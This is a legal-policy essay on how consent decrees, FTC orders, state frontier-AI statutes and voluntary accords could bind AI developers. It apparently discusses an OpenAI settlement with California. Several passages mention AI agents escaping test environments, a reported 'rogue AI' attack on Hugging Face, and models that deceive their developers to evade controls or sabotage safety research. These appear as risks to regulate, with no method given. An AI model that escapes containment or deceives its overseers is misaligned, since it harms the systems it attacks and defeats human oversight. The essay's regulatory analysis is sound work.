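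The best reply is that a decree can require precautions, so that skipping one is a breach before any harm occurs. In EPIC's case, Jackson noted that even if Google's new policy would have violated the order, the company could not be punished yet, because the policy had not taken effect. If the order had required Google to obtain an outside review 60 days before any such change, skipping the review would have been a breach while users' data was still separate. Similarly, a developer that starts a test without first trying to break out of the test environment has breached the specimen isolation clause before any agent escapes, and the state can stop the test without waiting for someone to be harmed.

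This reply works only if someone notices the skipped step and the step was the right one to require. A developer could pass every required test and still release a model with a dangerous ability that the tests missed. No sanction would apply, since the developer would have obeyed the decree. For activities where a single failure could be irreversible, the state should require the developer to show that the activity is safe before it begins, and the monitor should be able to reject a weak safety case at that point.

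## Changing or ending an agreement

A penalty or an automatic halt works only while the duty it enforces is in effect. A decree written for today's AI models may need new terms within a year or two, and the company or a later government may want to end it early. So far, loosening an order by agreement has been much quicker than tightening one over a company's objection. The stricter terms that the FTC proposed for Meta in May 2023 had not taken effect by early December 2026. The agency withdrew its order against Rytr, a small AI company, about a year after issuing it, with Rytr's consent.

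### Three ways to change an order

The simplest way to change or end an agreement is for both sides to consent. The FTC's commissioners can then change the agency's own order, but changing a consent decree also requires the judge's approval.

In August 2026 the Department of Justice, with TikTok's consent, asked a federal court in California to end a 2019 decree on children's privacy. PPC Land's *TikTok pays $400 million* (2026) reports that the request was part of a larger settlement, under which TikTok would owe the last $100 million only when the court ended the decree. The department had sued TikTok in 2024 for violating that decree, according to Fairplay's *Statement on the DOJ's $400 million settlement with TikTok & ByteDance* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that TikTok had since changed its ownership, management and compliance functions. Such changes might justify ending the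 decree, but ComplexDiscovery pointed out that the government did not mention any sum of money in its motion. A judge deciding whether a decree is still needed should know that $100 million depends on the decision, so an AI decree should require the parties to disclose any such payment.

If the parties disagree, either can ask the judge to change or end the decree under Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The judge can do so if a party has already satisfied the judgment, if a court has reversed an earlier ruling on which it was based, or if applying it in the future "is no longer equitable". Most disputes over old decrees are about the third ground.

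The FTC's third option is to reopen its own order. To do so, it must believe that changed facts, changed law or the public interest requires a new order. The company has 30 days to answer, and the FTC holds a hearing if the two sides dispute important facts. The commissioners then decide, but the company can appeal to a federal court.

### The test for changing a decree

The leading case on Rule 60(b)(5) is about a jail in Boston. In 1979 Suffolk County settled a lawsuit over conditions there by agreeing to build a new jail with a separate cell for each inmate. The number of inmates then grew faster than the county expected, and in 1989 the sheriff asked to put two men in some of the cells. The lower courts refused, relying on an old rule that a party had to show a "grievous wrong" to change a settlement of this kind.

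The U.S. Supreme Court replaced that rule with a more flexible one in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). The party that wants a change must show that facts or law have changed significantly and that its proposal is "suitably tailored" to the change. New facts can justify a modification if they make compliance substantially more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing it unchanged would harm the public interest. A party normally cannot rely on something it expected when it signed. The new terms should solve only the problem that the change created, and the Court warned against rewriting a decree so that it requires no more than the constitutional minimum.

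The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Horne v. Flores* (2009) made it easier for governments to escape court orders. Arizona had been under orders since 2000 to improve its teaching of students learning English. The lower courts had concentrated on whether the state was spending enough. By five votes to four, the justices held that the lower courts should also have asked whether Arizona now complied with the law in some other way. The Court stressed that responsibility should return promptly to state officials when circumstances allow.

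A company cannot claim that kind of deference, because it is not elected. Courts first disagreed about whether even *Rufo* applied outside cases about public institutions (Goldfarb, 1997, *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*), but two federal appeals courts soon applied it to antitrust decrees, including AT&T's. An AI developer would therefore probably get *Rufo*'s flexible test in federal court. California's courts, which would oversee a settlement of the state's case against OpenAI, use a slightly looser test. A judge there can modify an injunction if the facts have materially changed, the law has changed, or modifying it would serve "the ends of justice".

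### Applying *Rufo* to a decree for one generation of models

Suppose OpenAI signs a decree in 2027 with the specimen isolation clause, which bans any route to the internet during training. Two years later, the company develops models that keep learning while they work for customers online, and it asks a federal judge to delete the clause. The judge would consider four questions.

1. **Have the facts changed significantly?** Probably yes. The clause assumed that training happened in a sealed environment, and the new models do not train that way. A preference for cheaper testing would not be enough.
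2. **Did OpenAI expect the change when it signed?** This would probably be the hardest question. A company that tells investors its models will improve rapidly cannot easily say that progress surprised it, but it may not have foreseen this particular method. Research plans from 2027 would be the best evidence. If OpenAI did foresee the method, it would have to show that it signed in good faith and had made a reasonable effort to comply.
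3. **Does the change make the clause much more onerous, unworkable or harmful to the public?** OpenAI could say that the clause bans its best method while competitors use it freely. The state could answer that preventing a risky kind of training was the clause's purpose.
4. **Does the proposal fit the problem?** No, because an exception for approved and logged connections would be enough. Nor could OpenAI replace the whole decree with the minimum that California's AI statutes require.

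OpenAI would therefore have a fair chance of winning a narrow exception but not of ending the decree. Until the judge ruled, it would have to obey the original clause, so it would have a reason to raise the problem early.

When new technology makes a clause too weak, as it would the specimen safety case clause, the state rather than the company would have to ask for the change and carry the burden of proof. The Supreme Court held in 1968 that the government can seek tougher terms when an antitrust decree has failed to achieve its purpose. But that decree followed a trial, and a judge may be more reluctant to add duties to a settlement because the company never agreed to them.

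### The FTC's attempt to tighten Meta's order

The dispute over Meta's privacy order shows how long a contested change can take. In May 2023 the FTC issued an order to show cause, a document in which the agency proposes changes and invites the company to object. The FTC alleged that Meta had failed to run an effective privacy program and had let some apps keep receiving users' information after saying their access would end. It also alleged that the Messenger Kids app had let children talk to people their parents had not approved.

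The FTC wanted to ban Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, for example by using it to target ads or improve algorithms. It also wanted to stop Meta from releasing new or modified products until its assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program had no material gaps. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a ban on releasing new models until the monitor approved the company's safety program.

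The commissioners voted 3–0 to start the process, but Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* reports that one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, questioned whether the ban on using minors' data was closely enough related to the earlier violations or order. The law firm called the proposal "extraordinary". Supporters led by EPIC replied that the Messenger Kids violations were new facts. Their *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order* argued that the 2020 settlement had resolved only the consumer protection claims the FTC knew about in June 2019.

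EPIC's argument has a weakness, since the Messenger Kids problem ended in July 2019, before the 2020 order took effect. The FTC had learned something new about past events, but the facts had not changed since the order. An AI decree could avoid this dispute by stating that a newly discovered incident counts as a change of facts, even if it happened before the company signed.

#### Who has the power to change the order

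Meta and the FTC have spent most of the time since 2023 arguing about whether the FTC or a court can change the privacy terms of their 2020 settlement. The settlement consisted of a five-page court order, which dealt with the $5 billion penalty, and an attachment containing the privacy terms, which the FTC then issued as its own order. Meta asked the federal court to stop the FTC's proceeding, arguing that only the court could change the terms. Judge Timothy Kelly ruled in November 2023 that he had no jurisdiction because the privacy terms were part of the FTC's order.

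In its January 2025 *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, the FTC rejected Meta's argument that one party cannot rewrite a contract alone. The commissioners reasoned that the agency has a duty to protect the public and is not merely a party to a contract. They also pointed out that Facebook had accepted in 2011 that the FTC could modify the company's order in the same way as other orders. Meta's lawyer had told them that the 2020 order left out the language allowing this and that "one has to assume that that is intentional" (FTC, *Facebook OTSC Hearing Oral Argument*, 2024).

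In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit reversed Kelly in *United States v. Facebook, Inc* (2025). The court found the wording of the two documents unclear, so it relied mainly on the opinion Kelly had written when he approved the settlement. He had repeatedly described the privacy terms as part of his order, so the court held that he had kept jurisdiction over them and sent the case back to him to consider Meta's arguments.

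Meta renewed its motion, and the government opposed it in April 2026. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) quotes the government as saying that Meta settled knowing that the law let the FTC modify "its own administrative order". The government under President Trump thus still supported a proceeding begun under President Biden, at least on the question of the FTC's power. Meta's separate constitutional suit against the proceeding has been on hold since July 2025, according to *Judge Stays FTC, Meta Dispute Over Privacy Consent Order Changes* (Mealey's, 2025). In late 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, Meta's lawyer told the D.C. federal judge that his court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement. No ruling was public by early December.

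If Meta wins, the FTC will probably have to persuade a judge under Rule 60(b)(5) before it can tighten the terms. The public interest ground would no longer be enough. The 2020 settlement could have prevented this dispute with one sentence naming the body that can change each term and the test it must apply. An AI decree should include such a sentence, and the parties should repeat it whenever they replace the decree.

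### Attempts to loosen FTC orders

#### X's motion in 2023

In July 2023 X, formerly Twitter, asked a federal court in San Francisco to end or modify its 2022 settlement with the FTC and to stop the agency from questioning Elon Musk under oath. X said the FTC's investigation was out of control and that agency staff had pressured EY, X's assessor, to reach unfavorable conclusions. The government answered that it had good reason to ask whether X was still complying, because former employees had described a chaotic workplace.

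Judge Thomas Hixson denied the motion that November, concluding that X's privacy and security duties came from the FTC's order, which he could not change. The D.C. Circuit later reached the opposite conclusion about Facebook's similar settlement, so a company's right to go to a judge may depend on details of the paperwork. X's main complaint also fitted the *Rufo* test poorly, because an investigator's excessive demands may justify limiting them but do not show that users' data no longer needs protection.

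#### The AI Action Plan and Rytr

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC first acted on this instruction on December 22, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

Rytr sells an AI writing service, and one of its features drafted customer reviews. The FTC's 2024 complaint alleged that the feature gave people the means to deceive consumers and was itself an unfair practice. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, and the complaint asserted that the feature had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled by agreeing not to offer any service that generates reviews. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republican commissioners, dissented.

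By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives three main reasons for withdrawing the ban:

- The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, or that the company knew of one.
- A tool that drafts reviews also has honest uses. Ferguson's dissent had compared Rytr to makers of pencils and printers, whose products can also help people deceive others.
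- Since Rytr had not broken the law, the order did not protect consumers but did burden AI innovation.

The lack of evidence that the reviews were published is a serious weakness in the original case. Those who approved the order could reply that a tool for producing reviews in bulk, with details its user never supplied, is likely to mislead people, and that the FTC need not wait until people are misled. But the new majority disagreed with the previous one about the same complaint, without claiming that Rytr's business or the law had changed since 2024. The FTC said that reopening an order requires no "higher standard of public interest" than issuing one.

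Critics of the withdrawal also had no formal role in the process. Rytr gave up its right to notice and a hearing, so the commissioners heard from no opposing party. They could end a safety order against an AI developer the same way if the developer agreed. A future FTC could make such a withdrawal harder to justify by describing actual injuries in its complaint and getting the company to admit the main facts. The FTC used its power to reopen orders to end Rytr's, and it wants to use the same power to tighten Meta's. Weakening that power would therefore also make it harder for the agency to strengthen safety terms.

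### Should an agreement outlast the officials who signed it?

The law professor Michael McConnell raised the main democratic objection to long consent decrees in a 1987 article, *Why Hold Elections?* He argued that officials hold power only for a time and normally cannot stop their successors from changing policy, but a consent decree lets them do so. Officials who agree with the people suing them can accept a court order that requires the policy both sides want, and that policy stays in force after voters elect someone else. McConnell therefore wanted courts to be much less willing to hold new officials to such promises when the law did not require them.

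*Aging Injunctions and the Legacy of Institutional Reform Litigation* (2017) cites his article alongside other early critiques. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted part of the argument in *Horne*, warning that these orders can bind state and local officials "to their predecessors’ policy preferences". City Journal's *Free from Decree* welcomed the decision, complaining that decrees against governments "live forever" while mayors and governors come and go.

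McConnell was writing about decrees that bind governments, whereas an AI safety decree mainly binds a company. A new attorney general could decide not to enforce it or ask the judge to end it. McConnell's objection applies more strongly to the government's own promises. If California gave OpenAI a broad release, for example, a later attorney general could not revive the released claims, even if elected to do so. A promise to loosen one company's terms if the state settles with a competitor on easier ones would also bind later attorneys general.

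The argument for durable decrees is that the danger they address does not depend on who holds office. Most state attorneys general serve four-year terms, so a ten-year decree will cover at least two elections. A developer that expected its duties to end after the next election would have little reason to build expensive monitoring systems. It might even delay compliance and donate to a friendlier candidate.

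Long-lasting duties, such as testing the security of a sandbox, are easiest to defend when they protect the public from a specific danger the company has already created. They are harder to defend when they set broad policies on which voters disagree, such as limits on how powerful a released model may be. Those policies belong in legislation, or at least in terms that a new official can reopen at a scheduled review.

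### Federal override of state law

A change in federal law could undo a state decree even if the state and its voters still supported it. On December 11, 2025, eleven days before the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr, President Trump signed an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* describes the executive order as a response to the growing number of state AI laws. It creates a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws and calls for federal legislation to replace many of them. The executive order cannot cancel a state law or a court's decree by itself, but an act of Congress could.

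The Supreme Court dealt with a similar change in 1961. A 1945 decree barred a railroad and its unions from discriminating against workers who did not join a union. Congress later allowed agreements that required railroad workers to join one, and the unions asked a judge to change the decree. The Supreme Court held that the judge should have changed it, since the parties' earlier consent did not justify enforcing terms that the law no longer supported.

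Whether an AI decree survived would depend on the wording of the new federal law. If Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for AI, a decree based on California's general laws against deception and nuisance might well remain in force. A ban on any state "requirement" for AI safety would threaten the decree much more, because courts have often read that word to include duties under general state law.

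Contracts may resist federal override better than consent decrees do. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that federal airline law blocked customers' claims against American Airlines under a state consumer protection statute, but not their claims that the airline had broken its own promises. California's MOU with OpenAI could therefore be safer than a decree in this respect, even though an MOU is usually weaker. A drafter can try to get the advantages of both by writing in the decree that each duty is also a contractual promise, which continues as far as federal law allows if the court's order ends.

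### Drafting for change

**Expiry dates.** A decree with no end date can remain in force long after people have forgotten it. In 2018 the Department of Justice began asking courts to end nearly 1,300 old antitrust judgments, many of them decades out of date. But a decree with a fixed end date may expire while the danger remains. The drafters could link the end to results. The decree might last seven years, plus two more if the monitor finds a serious weakness in the final year, and the judge could extend it again on the same ground. This would be fairer than the MOU, which OpenAI can end only with the state's consent.

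Once a year, the monitor should list every clause that no longer fits the developer's models. The parties would have 60 days to agree on revisions before the judge decides. The decree should also state that a new training method or a large rise in dangerous abilities counts as a significant change, even if the parties expected it. A judge would probably respect that wording, and it would avoid the hardest question in the *Rufo* test.

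**Updating to a named standard.** Some terms can change without a hearing if the decree ties them to an outside standard that is updated. Under the 2026 Meta judgment, the certification of age checks must refer to global best practices, the international standard ISO 27566, or an equivalent, according to PPC Land. This gives the tester a current standard, but having three alternatives leaves room to choose the easiest. An AI decree should name one standard and apply each stricter version 90 days after publication. A weaker version should apply only with the state's consent, because developers often help write technical standards. For now, this approach suits ordinary computer security better than the containment of AI agents.

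**Several government parties.** The Meta judgment has 51 governments on one side, so if one attorney general changed their mind, Meta would still be bound elsewhere. If Meta accepts a stricter time limit or night block in another state within two years, it must extend the same term to the 51 within 30 days. But shared control can also prevent enforcement. According to PPC Land, the states can enforce the judgment's ban on misleading claims about teen safety features only if most members of a six-office committee agree.

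A consent decree with an AI developer should let any government party enforce it alone but require all of them to agree before asking the judge to weaken it. Delaware would be a natural partner for California, since it already has similar terms with OpenAI. The parties should publish any proposal to weaken the decree 30 days before the hearing, and the monitor should tell the judge how the change would affect safety. Otherwise the judge might hear only from people who want the duty to end.

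## What a settlement with one company cannot do

A decree binds only the company that signed it, even if it outlasts the officials who negotiated it. Legal scholars have criticized governing by settlement for decades, and most of their objections apply to frontier AI. Statutes avoid some of these problems, but the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois depend heavily on safety rules that developers write for themselves.

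### The case against governing by settlement

Owen Fiss, a law professor at Yale, set out the classic objections to settlement in *Against Settlement* (1984). He argued that settlement, like plea bargaining, clears a court's docket without necessarily doing justice. One side may accept poor terms because it cannot afford a trial, and the people who sign may lack the authority to speak for everyone affected. Without a trial, the judge also lacks the findings needed to enforce or revise the terms later. Above all, Fiss thought courts exist to explain and enforce public values, which they cannot do in a case that never reaches judgment.

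#### It binds only the signer

A decree with OpenAI would leave Anthropic, Google, Meta and every foreign developer free to continue as before. If it slowed OpenAI down, a less careful competitor might benefit.

A decree binds only the company that signs it, and how much that matters depends on the danger. The risk that an agent will escape from OpenAI's test environment comes from OpenAI, so better containment there protects the public whatever its rivals do. Rivals can more easily undermine limits on which models OpenAI releases. If a decree led OpenAI to withhold a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a rival released an equally capable one a month later, the decree would have delayed the danger by a month.

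Settlements do influence companies that have not signed them. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the FTC's privacy settlements work much like common law, the body of rules that judges build case by case. Lawyers study each new complaint and order and advise their clients to avoid the same conduct.

This influence is limited because a company that ignores another company's settlement does not violate any order. In the Wyndham data security case, the appeals court agreed with the hotel group that consent orders were of little use for working out what the law required, since they contained no admission of liability and dealt with future conduct. The court found the FTC's published complaints more helpful. A state that wants its settlement with one AI developer to guide the others should therefore explain in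 a published complaint which precautions were missing and why that was unlawful.

Foreign developers are a problem for statutes too. Whichever legal tool it uses, a state can do little about a company that publishes its models online and has no staff or assets in the country.

#### It follows harm

A state usually needs an incident or a false statement before it has a claim to settle. The MOU with OpenAI was an exception because the company needed two attorneys general to accept its restructuring, but few developers will need a state's agreement in this way. This limit is serious for AI because the first major failure could be irreversible.

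Legislators also often wait for harm. On August 21, 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law it had lobbied against the year before. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). But a legislature can act before anything goes wrong. California's first frontier AI law took effect about six months before the attack.

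#### The public does not see the bargaining

Federal appeals judge Douglas Ginsburg and Joshua Wright, an antitrust scholar who became an FTC commissioner, warned in *Antitrust Settlements: The Culture of Consent* (2013) that agencies can use settlements to obtain terms a court might never order. An agency that does this regularly starts to act as a regulator, although no legislature has decided that it should. The settling companies' customers and competitors may have no say in the terms.

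Statutes also result from bargaining. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lost some of its safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. In July 2025, legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators, which they then removed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Late amendments also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and reduced the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

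The public can trace those concessions by comparing versions of the bill, but the parties to a settlement normally keep their drafts confidential. Federal antitrust law partly addresses this problem by requiring the Department of Justice, when it proposes a consent decree, to publish a statement describing the alternatives it actually considered. California could voluntarily publish a similar statement listing the safety terms it had asked for and given up.

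#### It leaves the law unsettled

If California settles with OpenAI, no court will decide whether an escaped AI agent can be a public nuisance, and the next state will face the same uncertainty. Ginsburg and Wright made a similar complaint about antitrust, where frequent settlements give courts fewer chances to develop the law.

A trial might not answer the question either. A California trial court's decision does not bind other judges, so the state would have to win a published appeal to set a precedent, which could take years. The state could also lose, as Oklahoma did in its opioid case. Solove and Hartzog's alternative, in which settlements gradually build a body of rules, is faster but less stable. The FTC's withdrawal of its order against Rytr showed how easily new commissioners can discard part of it.

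The state can reduce the drawbacks of settling by getting the developer to sign an agreed statement of facts. The statement would set no precedent, but it would give a judge a factual record to use when one side asks to change the decree, which answers one of Fiss's objections. It would also show other developers and legislators what went wrong.

### What the frontier AI statutes add

SB 53 binds every developer that meets its definitions, whether or not the company has agreed to anything or caused any harm. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same approach. In all three, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks.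 A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
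| Deadline if someone may soon be killed or seriously injured | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |

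Amendments cut New York's fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In return, the state gained a regulator with broad power to write rules, which California's agency lacks, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must pay a share of the regulator's costs.

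The statutes give governments information that a settlement with one company could not. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general. But the state must keep these summaries and the incident reports out of public records, so outsiders may learn as little from them as from a confidential settlement.

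#### Why the laws missed the Hugging Face attack

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside both the disclosure and the enforcement provisions of SB 53. The law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers its failure to cover the attack a mistake.

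New York and Illinois copied that definition, so a similar attack in 2027 might not be reportable in any of the three states. A state could argue that the attack fell under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The state would have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and that the developer was not running a test designed to provoke the deception.

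OpenAI's proposed amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and testing. It would cover conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That fits the Hugging Face attack well but leaves out an agent that damages a system without taking data, or one that attacks only OpenAI's own computers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, has a better definition, which counts any loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

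A settlement could fill this gap for one company immediately by imposing a 24-hour reporting duty like the one in the specimen monitor clause, while legislators debated the definition for everyone else.

#### What the Illinois audits can check

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. MoFo's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes good protections for the auditor's independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

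The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law's framework requirements, and the developer writes the framework. Like Google's privacy assessors, an Illinois auditor could accurately report that a company had followed its own weak rules.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two laws in September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813's criteria could eventually help a judge or attorney general choose a monitor for a consent decree.

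### When the developer writes the rules

The first public dispute over SB 53 began five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability for cyberattacks under the Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

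The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. It argued that a "High" cyber rating required safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

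Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI had conceded its framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

Real ambiguity would protect OpenAI in a contempt case. Its effect is less clear under SB 53, where the company wrote the rule it is accused of breaking. A judge might not want a developer to benefit from its own unclear drafting, but might also hesitate to penalize it for breaking an unclear rule. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, after the Hugging Face attack, safety experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards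 against misaligned models.

#### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison and on Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

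| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI commits to working with them | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
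| Model with critical capabilities | OpenAI commits to stopping further development | No equivalent commitment |
| Who judges the safeguards | A named internal group, the Safety Advisory Group | No equivalent assignment |

OpenAI's newer framework is weaker on several important points, as its critics say, but it is also broader, because it adds harmful manipulation and loss of control. It therefore covers the kind of risk most relevant to the Hugging Face attack, which the older document did not.

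OpenAI may not have followed the Frontier Governance Framework's requirement to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in all four categories. Forlini reports that OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. Forlini also reports that the Midas Project alleges at least three violations of SB 53 in 2026. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation for managing the most serious risks.

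That reply leaves it unclear which document OpenAI is legally required to follow. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks, so the attorney general could argue that both documents qualify. OpenAI could answer that it wrote only one of them to satisfy the statute. Even if a court agreed, the law would still bar the company from making false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

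The older framework has problems too. OpenAI had promised to add safeguards for models with critical capabilities before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI then rated Astra critical for cyberattacks without first updating the framework. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework and adopt new safeguards.

SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework without permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company under a consent decree cannot weaken its duties on its own, so such a settlement could make the best parts of the Preparedness Framework harder for OpenAI to abandon.

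No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. When California Attorney General Bonta announced his subpoena to OpenAI, he said his office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His later lawsuit alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but it appears to rely on older laws, which may offer broader remedies. SB 53 provides only for civil penalties, while the lawsuit's nuisance claim allows a judge to order OpenAI to remove the danger.

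### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Unlike a settlement with one developer, the accord included several of the main American competitors.

The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and create a board committee at each company to review the findings. They also said they would work to keep their AI tools from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

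The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Trump called the firms' accord "morally binding". The accord's steps could still be made law later. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing.

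There was little public evidence by early December that anyone had carried out the accord. Trump had spoken of a committee of about ten people to monitor it and promised to name an official to oversee it, but neither appears to have published findings. OpenAI's November pilot with outside evaluators resembles the promised audits, but OpenAI does not need the accord to run it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may not meet the accord's terms, because it belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the company's.

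Legislators or attorneys general could still use the accord as a starting point. A developer that publicly agreed to an external auditor will find it harder to argue that auditing is impossible. A decree would then have to supply the details the accord leaves open.

### Settling with several developers at once

Parallel settlements could give competing developers the same duties without waiting for a new law. The state would negotiate a separate decree with each company but use the same definitions, tests, reporting deadlines and expiry date. It could also add terms to address each developer's failures. Some states have already acted together. In August 2026, a group of State attorneys general (2026) warned OpenAI in a joint letter that they intended to take "decisive action" over its failure to ensure the safety of its products.

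Each decree would still need its own complaint, supported by evidence about that company. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, which a state could use to begin building a complaint. A developer with no known incident would have much less reason to sign. Terms that depend on rivals' acceptance, as in the Meta judgment, would not solve the problem of developers that refuse to sign.

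The American tobacco settlement of 1998 shows how a state can deal with companies that stay out of a settlement. Forty-six states settled with the four largest cigarette makers, which agreed to large yearly payments and limits on advertising. Dozens of smaller companies joined later. The states also passed laws requiring companies that had not joined to put money into escrow for the cigarettes they sold, so that staying out would not give them a large price advantage. A state could likewise pass a short law applying a decree's main safety duties to any large AI developer that had not accepted them.

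Uniform duties can also protect the largest companies from competition. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that OpenAI's call for a stricter SB 53 might help it keep its lead by hindering competitors. The state can reduce this risk by tying expensive duties to a model's dangerous abilities and the developer's size, so that a small company with a harmless model does not need a permanent team of monitors.

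#### Where antitrust law limits cooperation

Federal antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If AI developers agreed among themselves to delay their next models by six months, a court might treat this as an agreement to limit output, even if their motive was safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it had to ban its members from competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The justices held that the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

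Cooperation on safety can also hide an agreement to do less. In 1969, the Department of Justice accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment while they were supposedly cooperating to develop it. The carmakers settled through a consent decree.

A developer's separate promise to a state carries much less antitrust risk, because the agreement is with the government. Companies also have considerable protection when they jointly ask a government to act. A wholesaler claimed that the tobacco settlement had created a cartel. In 2001, a federal appeals court held that the alleged arrangement could violate antitrust law, but that the companies were immune because they had made it while petitioning the government.

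That immunity would probably not cover a private side agreement. If two developers signed similar decrees and then privately agreed to delay their models longer than the decrees required, the state's involvement would be a poor defense for the extra delay.

The state can reduce the antitrust risk of the negotiations by writing the common terms itself and meeting each developer separately. The terms should cover testing, containment and reporting, and leave prices and release dates to each company as long as its models pass the required tests. A monitor that works for several developers must not share one company's plans with another. If the developers need to discuss a shared safety test, they can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter would not stop a private plaintiff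 from suing.

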